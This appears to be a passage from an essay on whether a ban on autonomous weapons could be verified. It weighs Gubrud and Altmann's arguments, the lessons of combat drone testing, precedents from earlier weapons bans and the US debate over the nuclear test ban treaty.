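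Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a state could not hide cheating on a scale that mattered. Militarily useful autonomous weapons would need long development and large tests, which inspections and intelligence services should detect. This argument is less convincing now that Russia and Ukraine can test small autonomous drones in combat. It still has some force for large swarms and for expensive weapons such as uncrewed aircraft, because armies have to practise with them.

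A rule can also change what armies do even when no foreign inspector can check. Once a defence ministry writes human approval into a contract, engineers design the operator's station, testers fail munitions that attack without a command, and instructors train crews to expect a picture of the target. Secretly undoing these changes would involve many people. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. The pressure to comply is weaker in a country where a soldier who reports a violation goes to prison. After a disputed strike, a state could clear itself by producing sealed records, and refusing to produce them would invite blame.

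Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. Those weapons offered armies little that they could not get in other ways, while a munition that still works under jamming offers much more. The bans are therefore only modest evidence that a human approval rule would hold in a major war.

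Better verification might not persuade the governments that object. Altmann notes that states have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The US National Academies published technical studies in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.
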